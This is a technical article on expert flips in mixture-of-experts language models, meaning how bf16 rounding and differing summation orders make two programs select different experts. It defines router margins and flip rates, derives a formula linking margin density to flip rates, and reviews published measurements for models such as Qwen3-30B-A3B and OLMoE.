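# Measuring router margins and expert flips between implementations of a mixture-of-experts model

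## How a router chooses experts and why two programs can disagree

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) language model uses only a small part of its parameters on each word or word fragment. Many of its layers contain dozens or hundreds of small sub-networks, called experts. In each of these layers, a router scores the experts and picks a few to run on that word or fragment.

The router keeps the experts with the highest scores. If the last expert to make the cut and the first to miss it have almost the same score, a rounding error can swap them. Two programs that load the same weights and process the same text may then run different experts, which is called an expert flip. Flips matter to anyone who trains a model in one program and runs it in another, and to anyone who wants to know which experts a model used. How often they happen depends on how close the scores are at the cut-off and how much the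 two programs' arithmetic differs.

### One token through one layer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, typically a few thousand numbers long. The vector changes as it passes through a stack of layers, and its value at any point in the stack is the token's hidden state. Each layer has two main parts: attention, which mixes in information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward network, which transforms each token's vector separately. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer replaces the single feed-forward network with many separate ones, called experts.

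Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, set out the usual computation. Let x be the hidden state that enters the experts' part of the layer. The router is a learned matrix W with one row per expert, plus a bias b in some models, and it gives every expert a score:

s = Wx + b

Top-k selection keeps the k experts with the highest scores. These form the expert set S for this token at this layer. The program runs only those experts, multiplies each output by a gating weight g, and adds up the results:

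gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (sum of exp(sⱼ) over all j in S)

y = sum of gᵢ Eᵢ(x) over all i in S

Here Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i. The gating weights add up to 1, and an expert outside S does not affect y, even if its router score was almost high enough for selection.

Suppose a toy layer has four experts and runs the two with the highest scores. Expert A scores 2.0000, B 1.2500, C 1.2422 and D −0.5000, so the expert set is {A, B}. The gating weights are 0.679 and 0.321, and the layer's output is 0.679 times A's output plus 0.321 times B's. C is left out because its score is 0.0078 lower than B's.

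A mixture-of-experts model makes this choice for every token at each layer that has a router. Yoon and colleagues tested four such models. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30.5 billion parameters, uses 3.3 billion of them per token, and picks 8 of 128 experts at each of 48 layers. OLMoE-1B-7B picks 8 of 64 at each of 16 layers, and GPT-OSS-20B picks 4 of 32 at each of 24 layers. DeepSeek-V2-Lite picks 6 of 64 and also runs two shared experts on every token, which the router doesn't choose. For a text of 1,000 tokens, Qwen3-30B-A3B makes 48,000 routing decisions, each with a cut-off between the eighth expert and the ninth.

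Some programs transform the scores before ranking them. *Training Matryoshka Mixture-of-Experts for Elastic Inference-Time Expert Utilization* (2025) describes a version that applies a softmax over all the experts, selects from the results, and then rescales the chosen weights so that they add up to 1. In exact arithmetic, this gives the same experts and weights as the formulas above, because softmax preserves order and the common denominator cancels. Some models use a sigmoid instead, which also preserves order but gives different weights. With rounding, a transformation can make two unequal scores equal, so the selected experts may differ.

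### Why the order of addition matters

Each score is the sum of thousands of products, and the computer rounds as it adds them. Many models store their numbers in bf16, a 16-bit format with 8 significant binary digits. The gap between adjacent representable numbers is therefore wide, and it doubles each time the numbers double in size.

| Size of the number | Gap to the next bf16 number |
|---|---|
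| 0.5 to 1 | 0.0039 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.0078 |
| 4 to 8 | 0.0313 |
| 8 to 16 | 0.0625 |
| 128 to 256 | 1 |
| 256 to 512 | 2 |

In bf16, the result of 256 + 1 + 1 depends on the order of addition. From left to right, the first sum is 257, which bf16 cannot represent. It lies halfway between 256 and 258, and the standard rule rounds a halfway case to the neighbour whose last stored binary digit is 0, here 256. Adding the other 1 gives 256 again. Adding the two ones first gives 256 + 2 = 258. Floating-point addition is therefore not associative: (a + b) + c need not equal a + (b + c).

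The order of addition also matters at the size of typical router scores. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in bf16. Adding the two small numbers first gives about 1.0078, the next bf16 value above 1, while adding them with 1.0 in the middle gives exactly 1. In fp32, a 32-bit format with 24 significant binary digits, both orders give the same result for these three numbers. However, the paper also shows that the sum of 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 depends on the order even in fp32.

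These examples exaggerate what happens inside a single matrix multiplication. According to PyTorch's documentation page *Numerical accuracy* (2026), multiplications of 16-bit matrices typically keep the running sum in fp32. Some GPUs round parts of that sum to 16 bits for speed, and PyTorch allows this for bf16 by default. Even if the whole sum stays in fp32, a program that stores the result in bf16 must round it once at the end. If two orders of addition give sums on either side of the midpoint between two neighboring bf16 numbers, the stored results differ by the full gap between those numbers, however small the difference was before rounding.

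### What differs between programs with the same weights

Differences in the forward pass, the computation that leads from input tokens to output probabilities, must come from the program or its workload, and there are several possible causes. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* rejects the explanation that they arise because parallel hardware finishes thousands of calculations in no fixed order. Multiplying the same two bf16 matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gave bit-for-bit the same answer every time.

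- Kernels. A kernel is the code that carries out one operation on a GPU. Libraries hold several kernels for the same operation and may choose between them at run time, by hardware, batch size or data type. As Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, point out, such kernels are mathematically equivalent but often add in different orders.
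- Batch size. Programs process many texts together. When the batch is large, each GPU core can compute whole sums. When it is small, some cores would stand idle, so an efficient kernel splits each sum between cores and combines the parts afterwards. The result for one text can therefore depend on how many other texts happen to be in the batch.
- The number and type of GPUs. If several GPUs share a matrix multiplication, each may add up its own portion before the program combines them, and the number of GPUs then sets the grouping. Kernels that ignore batch size do not remove differences between GPU types, as *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) notes.
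- Fused operations. A fused kernel performs several steps in one go. It may skip a rounding that separate kernels perform when they store the intermediate result.
- Number format. One program may compute router scores in fp32 and another in bf16, or one may hold compressed weights.
- The tie-breaking rule. Between 1 and 2 there are only 128 bf16 numbers, so exact ties between bf16 scores are quite possible in a layer with 128 experts. For its top-k function, PyTorch does not guarantee which of several equal elements comes back, and the answer may vary from one call to the next. In MindSpore, another machine-learning library, the rule for equal elements goes by the smaller index.

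Yuan and colleagues measured how some of these causes affect a model's answers. They ran four models under 12 configurations, combining two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on a set of competition mathematics problems, the standard deviation of accuracy across the configurations was 9.15 percentage points in bf16, 5.74 in fp16 (a 16-bit format with 11 significant bits) and zero in fp32. All four models were dense, meaning they have no router and every token passes through the same feed-forward networks. Rounding can therefore change a model's answers even when there is no routing.

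Two programs can agree exactly, but making them do so takes a lot of work. RadixArk's *Miles v0.1* (2026), a report on software for training language models, describes a mode in which the program that generates text and the program that trains on it assign identical probabilities to every sampled token. To achieve this, RadixArk's developers gave both programs the same attention kernel and matrix multiplications whose results don't depend on batch size, switched off several fused kernels, and fixed how GPUs combine partial sums. The mode runs more slowly and supports two small dense models. Miles does not guarantee identical probabilities for an MoE model, so a user has to measure the disagreement.

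### Teacher forcing

A language model writes by choosing a token, appending it to the text and running again on the longer text, so one different token changes the input to everything that follows. Thinking Machines Lab sampled 1,000 answers to one prompt from Qwen3-235B-A22B, a large MoE model, always taking the most probable token, and got 80 different texts. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, they split, with 992 answers giving Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Once two texts differ, comparing their expert sets would reveal little about the programs, because the model is processing different inputs.

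Teacher forcing avoids this by giving both programs the same fixed sequence of tokens, regardless of what either would have written itself. The term comes from the training of recurrent neural networks, where the trainer feeds in the correct previous value instead of the network's own guess. Ma and colleagues used this method. They had SGLang, a program for serving models, write answers to 2,048 mathematics problems, about 20 million tokens in all, and then passed the same tokens through Megatron, a program for training models.

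Teacher forcing gives both programs the same tokens, but their hidden states can still differ. Rounding differences from earlier layers, and from earlier tokens through attention, reach the router. A program that generates text processes one new token at a time, while a program that receives a finished text can process all its tokens in one pass, so the two may add numbers in different orders. For this reason, RadixArk's exact mode runs each finished text through the generating program again in a single pass before it compares probabilities.

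### Small causes and large effects

Most operations in a language model are continuous, so the change in the output shrinks towards zero as the change in the input does. An MoE layer is also continuous as long as the expert set stays the same, but the selection of experts is not. *ProbMoE* (2026), a paper on training routers, describes the selection as a piecewise-constant function of the scores, which stays fixed within a region and jumps where two experts change places in the ranking.

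In the toy layer, B was ahead of C by 1.2500 to 1.2422, which is a single bf16 step. Suppose that a second program adds in another order and gets 1.2422 for B and 1.2500 for C. The gating weights are still 0.679 and 0.321, but the 0.321 now multiplies the output of C. The layer's output has moved by

0.321 × (E_C(x) − E_B(x))

and nothing in this expression depends on how small the rounding error was. Its size depends on the gating weight at the cut-off and on how differently the two experts treat this token. The gating weight has an upper limit. Where gating weights follow the ranking, the last expert chosen has the smallest of k weights that add up to 1, so its share is at most 1/k, or one eighth in Qwen3-30B-A3B.

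The effect of a changed expert set varies from token to token. Yoon and colleagues replaced the expert set at the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B with 32 sampled alternatives of the same size, and recorded the probability the model gave to the next token of a correct solution. The choice of set hardly mattered on 78.7% of tokens. On the most uncertain 6.9%, the normal set gave the correct token an average probability of 40.2%, compared with 60.6% for the best of the 33 sets. Swapping a single expert at the cut-off should usually have a smaller effect, because the alternatives could differ from the normal set in several experts and the comparison uses the best set.

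Dense models also rank options, but only at the end, when the program picks the next token. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, one run ranked "know" above "have" by 49.75% to 43.91%, while another ranked "have" above "know" by 46.65% to 46.64%. Under teacher forcing, this final choice doesn't affect later steps because the next token is already fixed. The 48 rankings inside Qwen3-30B-A3B still affect the computation that follows them.

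### Reading the routes of an open-weight model

Different programs can run the same open-weight model, so a researcher who wants to see the routing must extract it from the program they use. One way is to attach a hook, a piece of code that runs whenever a given module runs. *Launch-Bound and Substitutable* (2026), a study of MoE models at reduced precision, placed hooks on every router and recorded the chosen experts by layer and token position, using the same 100 prompts at every precision. This works if the program keeps the router as a separate module. If the router is part of a fused kernel, or if the researcher also wants the scores, the gating weights and the individual expert outputs, they may have to rewrite the forward pass.

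The rewritten program will report its own routes correctly, but these may differ from the original program's routes, since a rewrite can change the kernels, fusions, batch shapes and tie-breaking all at once. RadixArk gives an example from training. If the generating program used experts 2 and 7 for a token and the training program selects 2 and 8, the update changes expert 8, which contributed nothing to that token, and leaves out expert 7, which did. Ma and colleagues found that SGLang and Megatron selected different experts in about 10% of routing decisions.

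One way to avoid this disagreement is to compute in integers, where the order of addition doesn't change the result. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) describes a program that does this for the whole forward pass, so it records the same routes for OLMoE-1B-7B or Qwen3-30B-A3B on any machine. The paper notes that routes recorded in floating point may differ between machines near a tie unless someone fixes the order of every sum. The integer program's routes may still differ from those of the floating-point program that people actually use, so a researcher who wants to attribute them to that program has to run both on the same tokens and count the differences.

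## Defining the margin and the flip rate, and predicting one from the other

The router margin measures how close a routing decision came to a different result. It is the gap at the cut-off between two selection scores, the numbers that the program ranks:

m = s₍ₖ₎ − s₍ₖ₊₁₎

Here s₍ₖ₎ is the score of the last expert chosen and s₍ₖ₊₁₎ is the score of the first one left out. In the toy layer, m is 0.0078, the difference between the scores of B and C. A near-tie is a decision with a margin below some threshold, and a count of near-ties means little without that threshold.

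The margin is the only gap in the ranking that decides the expert set by itself. Two chosen experts can have almost equal scores and swap places without changing the set, and so can two experts that were both left out. Rastegar (2026) makes the same distinction in *Soft-to-Hard Routing in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Models* for routers that choose one expert. The gap between the top two scores determines how stable the choice is, while the smallest gap between any two scores also reflects near-ties among experts that had no chance of being chosen. A layer with 128 experts has 127 gaps between neighbours in the ranking, and with k = 8 the margin is the eighth.

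### Units

The same margin looks different in different units. For the toy layer, the values are:

| Unit | Margin between B and C |
|---|---|
| Logits (nats) | 0.0078 |
| Softmax probability over all four experts | 0.0018 |
| bf16 steps (ULPs) | 1 |
| Standard deviations of the token's four scores | 0.0085 |

Logits are usually the best choice. The difference between two logits is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their softmax probabilities, so its unit is the nat. A margin of 0.0078 nats means B's probability is 0.78% higher than C's, and a margin of 0.06 nats means it is 6.2% higher. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the margin unchanged.

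A margin in probabilities also depends on the experts that aren't near the cut-off. If the two experts at the cut-off have probabilities near 0.2, a logit gap of 0.06 nats is about 0.012 in probability. If the layer has many more experts and the two have probabilities near 0.02, the same gap is about 0.0012. Two layers can therefore have the same margins in logits but very different margins in probabilities.

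An ULP, or unit in the last place, is the gap between neighbouring representable numbers. Measuring the margin in ULPs shows whether a single rounding step could close it. The size of an ULP depends on the size of the scores. For example, two different bf16 scores between 8 and 16 are at least 0.0625 apart. When both scores round to the same number, the margin is zero and the tie-breaking rule determines which expert is selected.

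Dividing the margin by the standard deviation of the token's scores helps when comparing layers or models whose logits have different scales. The result can indicate the risk of a flip only if the rounding error is divided by the same number.

### Which scores to subtract

The margin has to be computed from the scores that the router ranks. In many models these are the logits, or softmax probabilities, which have the same order. DeepSeek-V3's router instead passes each logit through a sigmoid and adds a bias for each expert, which DeepSeek adjusted during training to spread tokens more evenly across experts. It ranks the biased scores but computes the gating weights from the unbiased ones.

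Suppose two experts at the cut-off have sigmoid outputs of 0.60 and 0.58 and biases of 0.00 and 0.03. Their selection scores are 0.60 and 0.61, so the router selects the second expert over the first by a margin of 0.01. Using the outputs without the biases would give a margin of 0.02 and the wrong expert.

DeepSeek-V3 also has two cut-offs. Each MoE layer has 256 routed experts in eight groups of 32. The program adds the two highest biased scores in each group and keeps the four groups with the highest totals. It then picks the eight highest-scoring experts in those groups. Each decision therefore has a group margin, which is the gap between the fourth and fifth highest group totals, and an expert margin, which is the gap between the eighth and ninth highest expert scores in the kept groups.

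A small example shows why the expert margin isn't enough. Three groups have two experts each, and the program keeps two groups and then two experts:

| Group | Scores | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90, 0.80 | 1.70 |
| 2 | 0.70, 0.50 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 0.84, 0.35 | 1.19 |

The program keeps groups 1 and 2 and picks the experts with scores of 0.90 and 0.80. The next-highest score in these groups is 0.70, so the expert margin is 0.10. But the group margin is only 0.01. If the 0.70 drops by 0.006 and the 0.84 in group 3 rises by 0.006, group 3 replaces group 2, and its best expert replaces the one with 0.80, even though that expert's own score hasn't changed. Ranking all six experts together wouldn't give the right margin either, because the second-highest score, 0.84, belongs to an expert in a group that the program excluded.

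### Counting flips

The flip rate is the share of routing decisions whose expert set differs between the two runs. Published papers use several other measures, sometimes under the same name. The next table gives each measure for a layer that picks 8 of 128 experts, when the eighth- and ninth-ranked experts swap places. The last column assumes a model with 48 such layers in which 1% of all decisions have exactly one such swap.

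| Measure | One swap | 1% of decisions with one swap |
|---|---|---|
| Expert set changed | 1 | 1% |
| Share of the eight slots replaced | 1/8 | 0.125% |
| Share of on/off states changed | 2/128 | 0.016% |
| Top-ranked expert changed | 0 | 0% |
| Token with a flip in any layer | 1 | between 1% and 48% |

The range in the last row is wide because the any-layer rate depends on whether flips fall on the same tokens, which a later section discusses.

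Wang, Zhu and Chen (2024) introduced the on/off measure in *ReMoE* and called it the flip rate. They marked each expert as active or inactive for each token in a fixed set, then measured the share of marks that changed from one training step to the next. Replacing one expert with another changes two marks, so the flip rate depends heavily on the total number of experts. If a router that picks one expert per token changed its choice for every token, the flip rate would be 25% with 8 experts and 6.25% with 32. Wang and colleagues also report a flip count, which is the flip rate multiplied by the number of experts and would be 2 in both cases.

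The top-ranked expert can change even when the set of selected experts doesn't. In *Smoothing the Top-k Exposure Boundary for Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, Chai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared two fine-tuned versions of OLMoE-1B-7B. They trained one with 8 active experts per token and the other with a number that varied between 6 and 10, then ran both with 8. On a sample from nine benchmarks, the top-ranked expert differed in 13.62% of decisions, and 7.08% of the selected slots differed, or about 0.57 of the 8 experts per decision.

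Neither figure gives the share of expert sets that changed, which could be anywhere from about 7%, if every changed set differed in all eight experts, to about 57%, if each differed by one. Since OLMoE has 64 experts per layer, the on/off measure for the same data would be 1.8%. These differences come from training, so they don't measure how often two programs disagree when running the same weights. But they show that one comparison can give 1.8%, 7% or 14%, and perhaps over 50%, depending on the measure.

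The measures also ignore how much a flip changes the layer's output. If the first and second experts have nearly equal scores and change places, both still run with nearly the same gating weights, and the output hardly changes. A swap at the cut-off has more effect when the gating weight there is large. Wang and colleagues give the example of a router that picks one of two experts and moves from weights of (0.51, 0) to (0, 0.51). Their own router switches on every expert whose score is above zero, rather than the top k, and uses the score as the expert's weight. Its weights might change from (0.01, 0) to (0, 0.01). Both cases count as two changed states, although the first moves about fifty times as much weight.

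### When a flip is impossible

A wide enough margin guarantees that the expert set stays the same. Suppose that no selection score differs by more than e between the reference stack and the test stack. Every chosen expert scored at least s₍ₖ₎ in the reference stack, so it scores at least s₍ₖ₎ − e in the test stack. Every other expert scored at most s₍ₖ₊₁₎, so it now scores at most s₍ₖ₊₁₎ + e. The gap between any chosen expert and any excluded one is therefore at least

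(s₍ₖ₎ − e) − (s₍ₖ₊₁₎ + e) = m − 2e

If m is greater than 2e, all the chosen experts stay ahead of all the others, and the set can't change. The proof makes no assumption about how the errors arise or whether they are random. In the toy layer, where m is 0.0078, errors below 0.0039 can't replace B with C. The two could tie if the margin were exactly 2e, and could change places if it were smaller, but only if the errors moved them towards each other.

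Shifting all the scores by the same amount doesn't change their order, so it makes sense to subtract any common shift before applying the condition. Suppose every score in the test stack is between 0.010 and 0.012 higher than in the reference stack. Without the subtraction, e is 0.012, and only a margin above 0.024 rules out a flip. After subtracting 0.011 from every change, e is 0.001, and a margin above 0.002 is enough.

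Group-limited routing needs a stricter condition. The sum of a group's two highest scores can move by up to 2e, so the group margin must be greater than 4e to guarantee that the same groups are selected. If they are, an expert margin greater than 2e guarantees that the same experts are selected.

With a single cut-off, the condition also implies that if no score moves by more than e, the flip rate is at most the share of decisions with margins of 2e or less. Rastegar calls the share of inputs within a given margin the boundary mass. The upper limit on the flip rate is usually far above the actual rate, because e is the largest error in any score, while the errors at the cut-off are typically smaller and often push the two experts' scores apart.

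### Predicting the average

Predicting how many near-ties flip requires knowing how densely the margins are packed near zero and how much the gap at the cut-off typically changes. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, derived the relation for output tokens, where a flip means that the most probable next token changes. This corresponds to k = 1 because only one token is chosen. The same algebra applies at the k-th place in a router's ranking, although Felicio did not test it there.

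Let D be the change in the gap between the k-th and (k+1)-th experts, so that the gap is m in the reference stack and m + D in the test stack. The two experts change places when D is below −m. If the gap shrinks by a small amount d, decisions with margins below d flip. Their share is about ρ(0) × d, where ρ(0) is the density of the margins at zero, meaning the share of decisions per nat of margin very close to zero.

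If D is as often positive as negative, only half of the changes shrink the gap. Averaging over all of them gives

flip rate ≈ ρ(0) × (mean of |D|) / 2

If each score has independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, then D has standard deviation σ√2 and a mean absolute value of 2σ/√π. The flip rate is then about ρ(0) × σ/√π, or 0.56 × ρ(0) × σ.

As an example, assume that margins follow an exponential distribution with a median of 0.06 nats. The next section covers measured margins. The density at zero is ln 2 / 0.06, or 11.6 per nat, so about 1.1% of decisions have a margin below 0.001 nats. The next table compares the approximation with the exact result for one pair of competing experts. The exact result comes from integrating over the whole exponential distribution.

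| Noise per score, σ (nats) | Approximate flip rate | Exact flip rate for one pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.65% | 0.65% |
| 0.01 | 6.5% | 5.9% |
| 0.05 | 33% | 21% |

While the noise is small, ten times as much noise gives about ten times as many flips. When the noise reaches 0.05, it is almost as large as the median margin. The approximation then fails because it treats the density of margins as constant, but the density has already fallen over that range.

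At σ = 0.001, a layer that picks 8 of 128 experts would have 0.08% of its slots replaced and 0.01% of its on/off states changed. In a model with 48 such layers, the average token would have 0.31 flips.

Flips concentrate at the smallest margins. If the noise is independent and Gaussian, a decision with margin m flips with probability Φ(−m / (σ√2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For σ = 0.001, this probability is 24% at a margin of 0.001 nats, 1.7% at 0.003 and 0.02% at 0.005.

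The example also shows how loose the 2e limit is. Among 128 scores with independent noise of 0.001, the largest error is typically about 0.0028, so the condition rules out a flip only when the margin is above 0.0056. About 6% of decisions have smaller margins, roughly ten times as many as flip.

### Estimating the density at zero

The median margin doesn't determine ρ(0). If margins were spread evenly between 0 and 0.12 nats, the median would still be 0.06, but the density at zero would be 8.3 per nat, so noise of 0.001 would flip 0.47% of decisions instead of 0.65%. Readers therefore can't predict the flip rate from a report that gives only a median or mean margin.

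A simple estimate of ρ(0) is the share of decisions with margins below a small threshold, divided by that threshold. In the exponential example, a threshold of 0.005 nats gives 11.2 per nat, close to the true 11.6, while 0.06 nats gives 8.3. Felicio tried something similar for output tokens, using the share of tokens with margins below 1 nat as an easily computed substitute for the density. On text generated by the models, this share had a correlation of 0.991 with the rate at which disturbances became flips, but ordinary written text was far from the line that fit the generated text.

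Rounding limits how small the threshold can be. When a program stores its scores in bf16, some margins are exactly zero and the next possible value is a full step away. Felicio found that extrapolating the density to zero from bf16 output scores gave an impossible negative value for 50 of 54 combinations of model and text, and computed the output scores in fp32 for every analysis of margins. A researcher studying a router can also use fp32 scores to estimate the density, but should still count flips with the scores the program uses.

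Exact ties can be common. In Felicio's bf16 models, the top two tokens tied in between 0.15% and 6.21% of steps, with a median of 1.16%. For a router, the share of ties depends on the step size and the density of margins near zero. If two scores differ by m, which is smaller than the step h, and their position relative to the steps is random, they round to the same number with probability 1 − m/h. With the exponential margins from the example, exact ties occur in 4.4% of decisions for bf16 scores between 1 and 2, and in 29% for scores between 8 and 16. Two programs with identical scores would choose different sets in all of these cases if one broke ties in favour of the lower index and the other in favour of the higher.

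### How well the approximation works

Felicio tested the formula on compressed and deliberately disturbed copies of 19 open language models. The changes included storing weights with fewer bits, setting some to zero, removing layers and adding random noise. Each copy processed the same text as its original, and Felicio compared the share of tokens that changed with the share predicted from the margin density and the mean change in the gap. The typical ratio of observed to predicted flips was between 0.93 and 1.09, depending on the type of text.

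The derivation assumes that D is symmetric, that its size doesn't depend on the margin, and that only one pair of options competes. Felicio checked the symmetry and found that, among tokens with small margins, the gap shrank in 50.4% of cases in the median test. The size of D may depend somewhat on the margin, and any such effect is part of the difference between observed and predicted rates. The third assumption held only partly, since a swap between the top two tokens accounted for a median of 87% of flips. In most of the others, a lower-ranked token overtook the top one.

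Flips by lower-ranked tokens partly offset another error. The density of margins decreased with distance from zero in all 42 combinations of model and text that Felicio analysed in fp32, which makes flips grow more slowly than the disturbance. Flips by lower-ranked tokens grow faster, and the two effects roughly cancelled out, but they might not in a router.

A router has more possible swaps at its cut-off than a program choosing one token does. The tenth expert can overtake the eighth, or the ninth can overtake the seventh. If scores are crowded around the cut-off, the one-pair assumption should fail at lower noise. Group-limited routing also violates this assumption, because a swap between two groups can replace an expert whose score wasn't close to the expert cut-off.

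Symmetry is a more reasonable assumption, even for some systematic errors. Suppose the test stack always scores expert 17 too high by 0.01. This widens the gap when expert 17 ranks eighth and narrows the gap when it ranks ninth, so the changes balance if expert 17 appears in both places about equally often.

Rastegar tested the link between boundary mass and flips in a simulated router that sent each input to one of two experts, depending on which side of a flat boundary the input was on. The inputs came from a Gaussian distribution. Rastegar moved the boundary from the distribution's centre towards its edge, and at each position applied the same small change to the router and counted the inputs that switched experts.

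| Distance of the boundary from the centre | Boundary mass | Flip rate | Flip rate / boundary mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 15.90% | 2.52% | 0.16 |
| 0.50 | 14.05% | 2.26% | 0.16 |
| 1.00 | 9.66% | 1.54% | 0.16 |
| 1.50 | 5.23% | 0.84% | 0.16 |
| 2.00 | 2.20% | 0.35% | 0.16 |
| 2.25 | 1.30% | 0.20% | 0.15 |

The flip rate fell to less than a tenth of its starting value, almost exactly in proportion to the boundary mass, with a correlation above 0.9999. The formula predicts this when the typical change in the gap stays the same size. However, the experiment had only two experts and one cut-off, and the disturbance was a change to the router rather than rounding error.

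### Rounding error may not look like Gaussian noise

None of these tests used differences in summation order, and rounding errors may not follow the Gaussian version of the formula. Yashwanth (2025), in *On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise in Batch-Invariant GPU Matrix Multiplication*, multiplied random vectors by random matrices on a GPU, once alone and once in a batch of 16. Each product had 1,024 outputs, and a flip meant that the largest output was not the same one in both versions. In bf16, the differences between the two versions had a standard deviation of 0.00117. Independent Gaussian noise of this size should have caused about 136 flips in 10,000 trials (1.36%), but there were none. In fp16, the prediction was about 17 flips, and again there were none.

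Yashwanth attributes this to correlated errors, which would move the top outputs up or down together and leave their order intact, but the correlations in the paper look far too weak. If the errors in two scores have correlation r, the typical change in their gap shrinks by a factor of √(1 − r), so preventing nearly all of the 136 predicted flips would take a correlation above 0.99 between the top two outputs. Terms linking different outputs made up 9% of the total in the table of error covariances for bf16 and 47% for fp16. There are about a million such terms, so the average correlation between two outputs is below 0.001.

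A more likely explanation is that most of the stored outputs were identical in the two versions and a few differed by a whole rounding step. Yashwanth did not test this. Suppose the gap between two scores stays the same in 99% of decisions and changes by 0.0078 in the other 1%. The change then has a standard deviation of 0.00078 and a mean absolute value of 0.000078. Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation has a mean absolute value of 0.00062, so the Gaussian formula would predict eight times as many flips as the general one.

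The general formula uses the mean of |D|, which a researcher can measure without assuming anything about the shape or correlation of the errors. The researcher records the selection scores from both stacks on the same tokens. For each decision, the researcher finds the k-th and (k+1)-th experts in the reference stack, computes the gap between those same two experts in the test stack, and subtracts the reference margin to get D. Averaging |D| over decisions with small margins is safest, because those are the decisions that can flip and their errors may differ from those of other decisions.

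## Margin distributions in two open models and their compressed copies

In an extension of the study of compressed models, Felicio also measured router margins in OLMoE-1B-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which both pick eight experts per layer. The median margin was between 0.047 and 0.078 nats, so in a typical decision the router gave the eighth expert a probability only 5% to 8% higher than the ninth's.

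Both models processed four kinds of text: their own answers to school mathematics problems and to multiple-choice exam questions, their continuations of Wikipedia excerpts, and real Wikipedia text. OLMoE also processed Python code that it had written. For each of these nine combinations of model and text, Felicio ran 64 sequences through the original model and nine altered copies, with teacher forcing. The alterations included rounding the weights to 4 or 8 bits, adding random noise to them, and quantizing them with GPTQ, which uses sample text to choose the rounded weights. All the copies kept the router weights in bf16. Felicio ran this extension after the main study and didn't register any predictions in advance.

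### How close the decisions are

Between 62% and 79% of routing decisions had a margin below 0.1 nats. This is close to the exponential distribution from the previous section, which puts 77% of margins below 0.1 nats when the median is 0.047 nats and 59% when it is 0.078 nats. Felicio reports only these ranges, without a full distribution or a breakdown by layer, so they don't determine the density at zero.

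The margins are small partly because the router's probabilities fall slowly with rank around the cut-off. *Certain Head, Uncertain Tail* (2026) averaged the softmax probabilities of Qwen3-30B-A3B's router at each rank across all layers, on science and mathematics questions. The top expert's average was more than 3.9 percentage points above the fifth's, but the fifth's was less than 1.5 points above the thirty-second's. The 27 gaps between neighbours from the fifth expert to the thirty-second therefore average less than 0.06 points. The number of experts also affects the margins. In the small models Xin trained in *MoE Pretraining* (2026), near-ties rose from 2.7% of decisions with 8 experts to 23% with 64.

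Papers on other models often report gaps that aren't router margins. Li, Jin and colleagues, studying a model with 512 experts per layer, use "top-k margin" for the difference between the highest and lowest logits among the eight selected experts, which doesn't involve the ninth expert. *How Sparse Probability Maps Shape Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) gives median gaps of 0.40 and 0.61 between the first and second experts for two kinds of router in small models. These gaps would be router margins only if the routers always picked one expert.

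For Mixtral-8x7B, which picks 2 of 8 experts, *Bandwidth-Efficient Adaptive Mixture-of-Experts via Low-Rank Compensation* (2025) gives average probabilities of 0.41 to 0.48 for the top expert and 0.17 to 0.20 for the second. The margin is the gap between the second and third experts. Since the eight probabilities add up to 1, the third must average at least 0.05, so the average margin is at most about 0.15 in probability and could be far smaller.

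### What bf16 does to a histogram of margins

The routers in Felicio's experiment produced bf16 logits, which can only take values on a grid. The paper doesn't give the size of these logits, and the number of grid steps in a typical margin depends on it:

| Size of the two logits | bf16 step | Steps in 0.047 nats | Steps in 0.078 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.0039 | 12 | 20 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.0078 | 6 | 10 |
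| 2 to 4 | 0.0156 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 to 8 | 0.0313 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 8 to 16 | 0.0625 | 0.75 | 1.25 |

The reported medians may themselves lie on the bf16 grid. Two bf16 numbers between 2 and 4 always differ by a multiple of 1/64, and to three decimals, 0.047 is 3/64 and 0.078 is 5/64. Neither is a multiple of 1/32, the spacing for logits between 4 and 8. Unless this is a coincidence, the logits at the cut-off were typically below 4 in magnitude, and a typical margin was at least three bf16 steps wide.

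In a histogram of such margins, exact ties form a spike at zero, followed by an empty stretch one step wide. Suppose margins follow an exponential distribution with a median of 0.06 nats, and the logits at the cut-off lie between 2 and 4. Before rounding, 16.5% of decisions have margins smaller than one step, spread almost evenly over that range. After rounding, 8.5% of decisions have a margin of exactly zero, 15.1% have a margin of one step and 12.6% have a margin of two steps, with no margins between these values.

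The effect on a count of near-ties depends on the threshold:

| Threshold (nats) | Share below it, exact scores | Share below it, bf16 scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 68.5% | 69.0% |
| 0.01 | 10.9% | 8.5% |
| 0.001 | 1.1% | 8.5% |
| 0.0001 | 0.1% | 8.5% |

At 0.1 nats, rounding makes almost no difference, so the measured range of 62% to 79% should be reliable. At 0.001 nats, the bf16 share is more than seven times too high. Leaving out the exact ties doesn't correct this, because the share then falls to zero.

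The same empty stretch explains the negative densities that Felicio got for output tokens. Their bf16 logits lay on a grid with steps of 0.0625 to 0.25 nats, so with exact ties excluded, there were no margins below the first step to extrapolate from. For one model, Gemma-3-4B, the estimated density was −0.012 per nat with bf16 logits and 0.097 with an fp32 output head, the last matrix multiplication, which turns the final hidden state into a logit for each possible token.

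The equivalent for a router is to multiply the same hidden state by the router matrix in fp32 and draw the histogram from the resulting scores.

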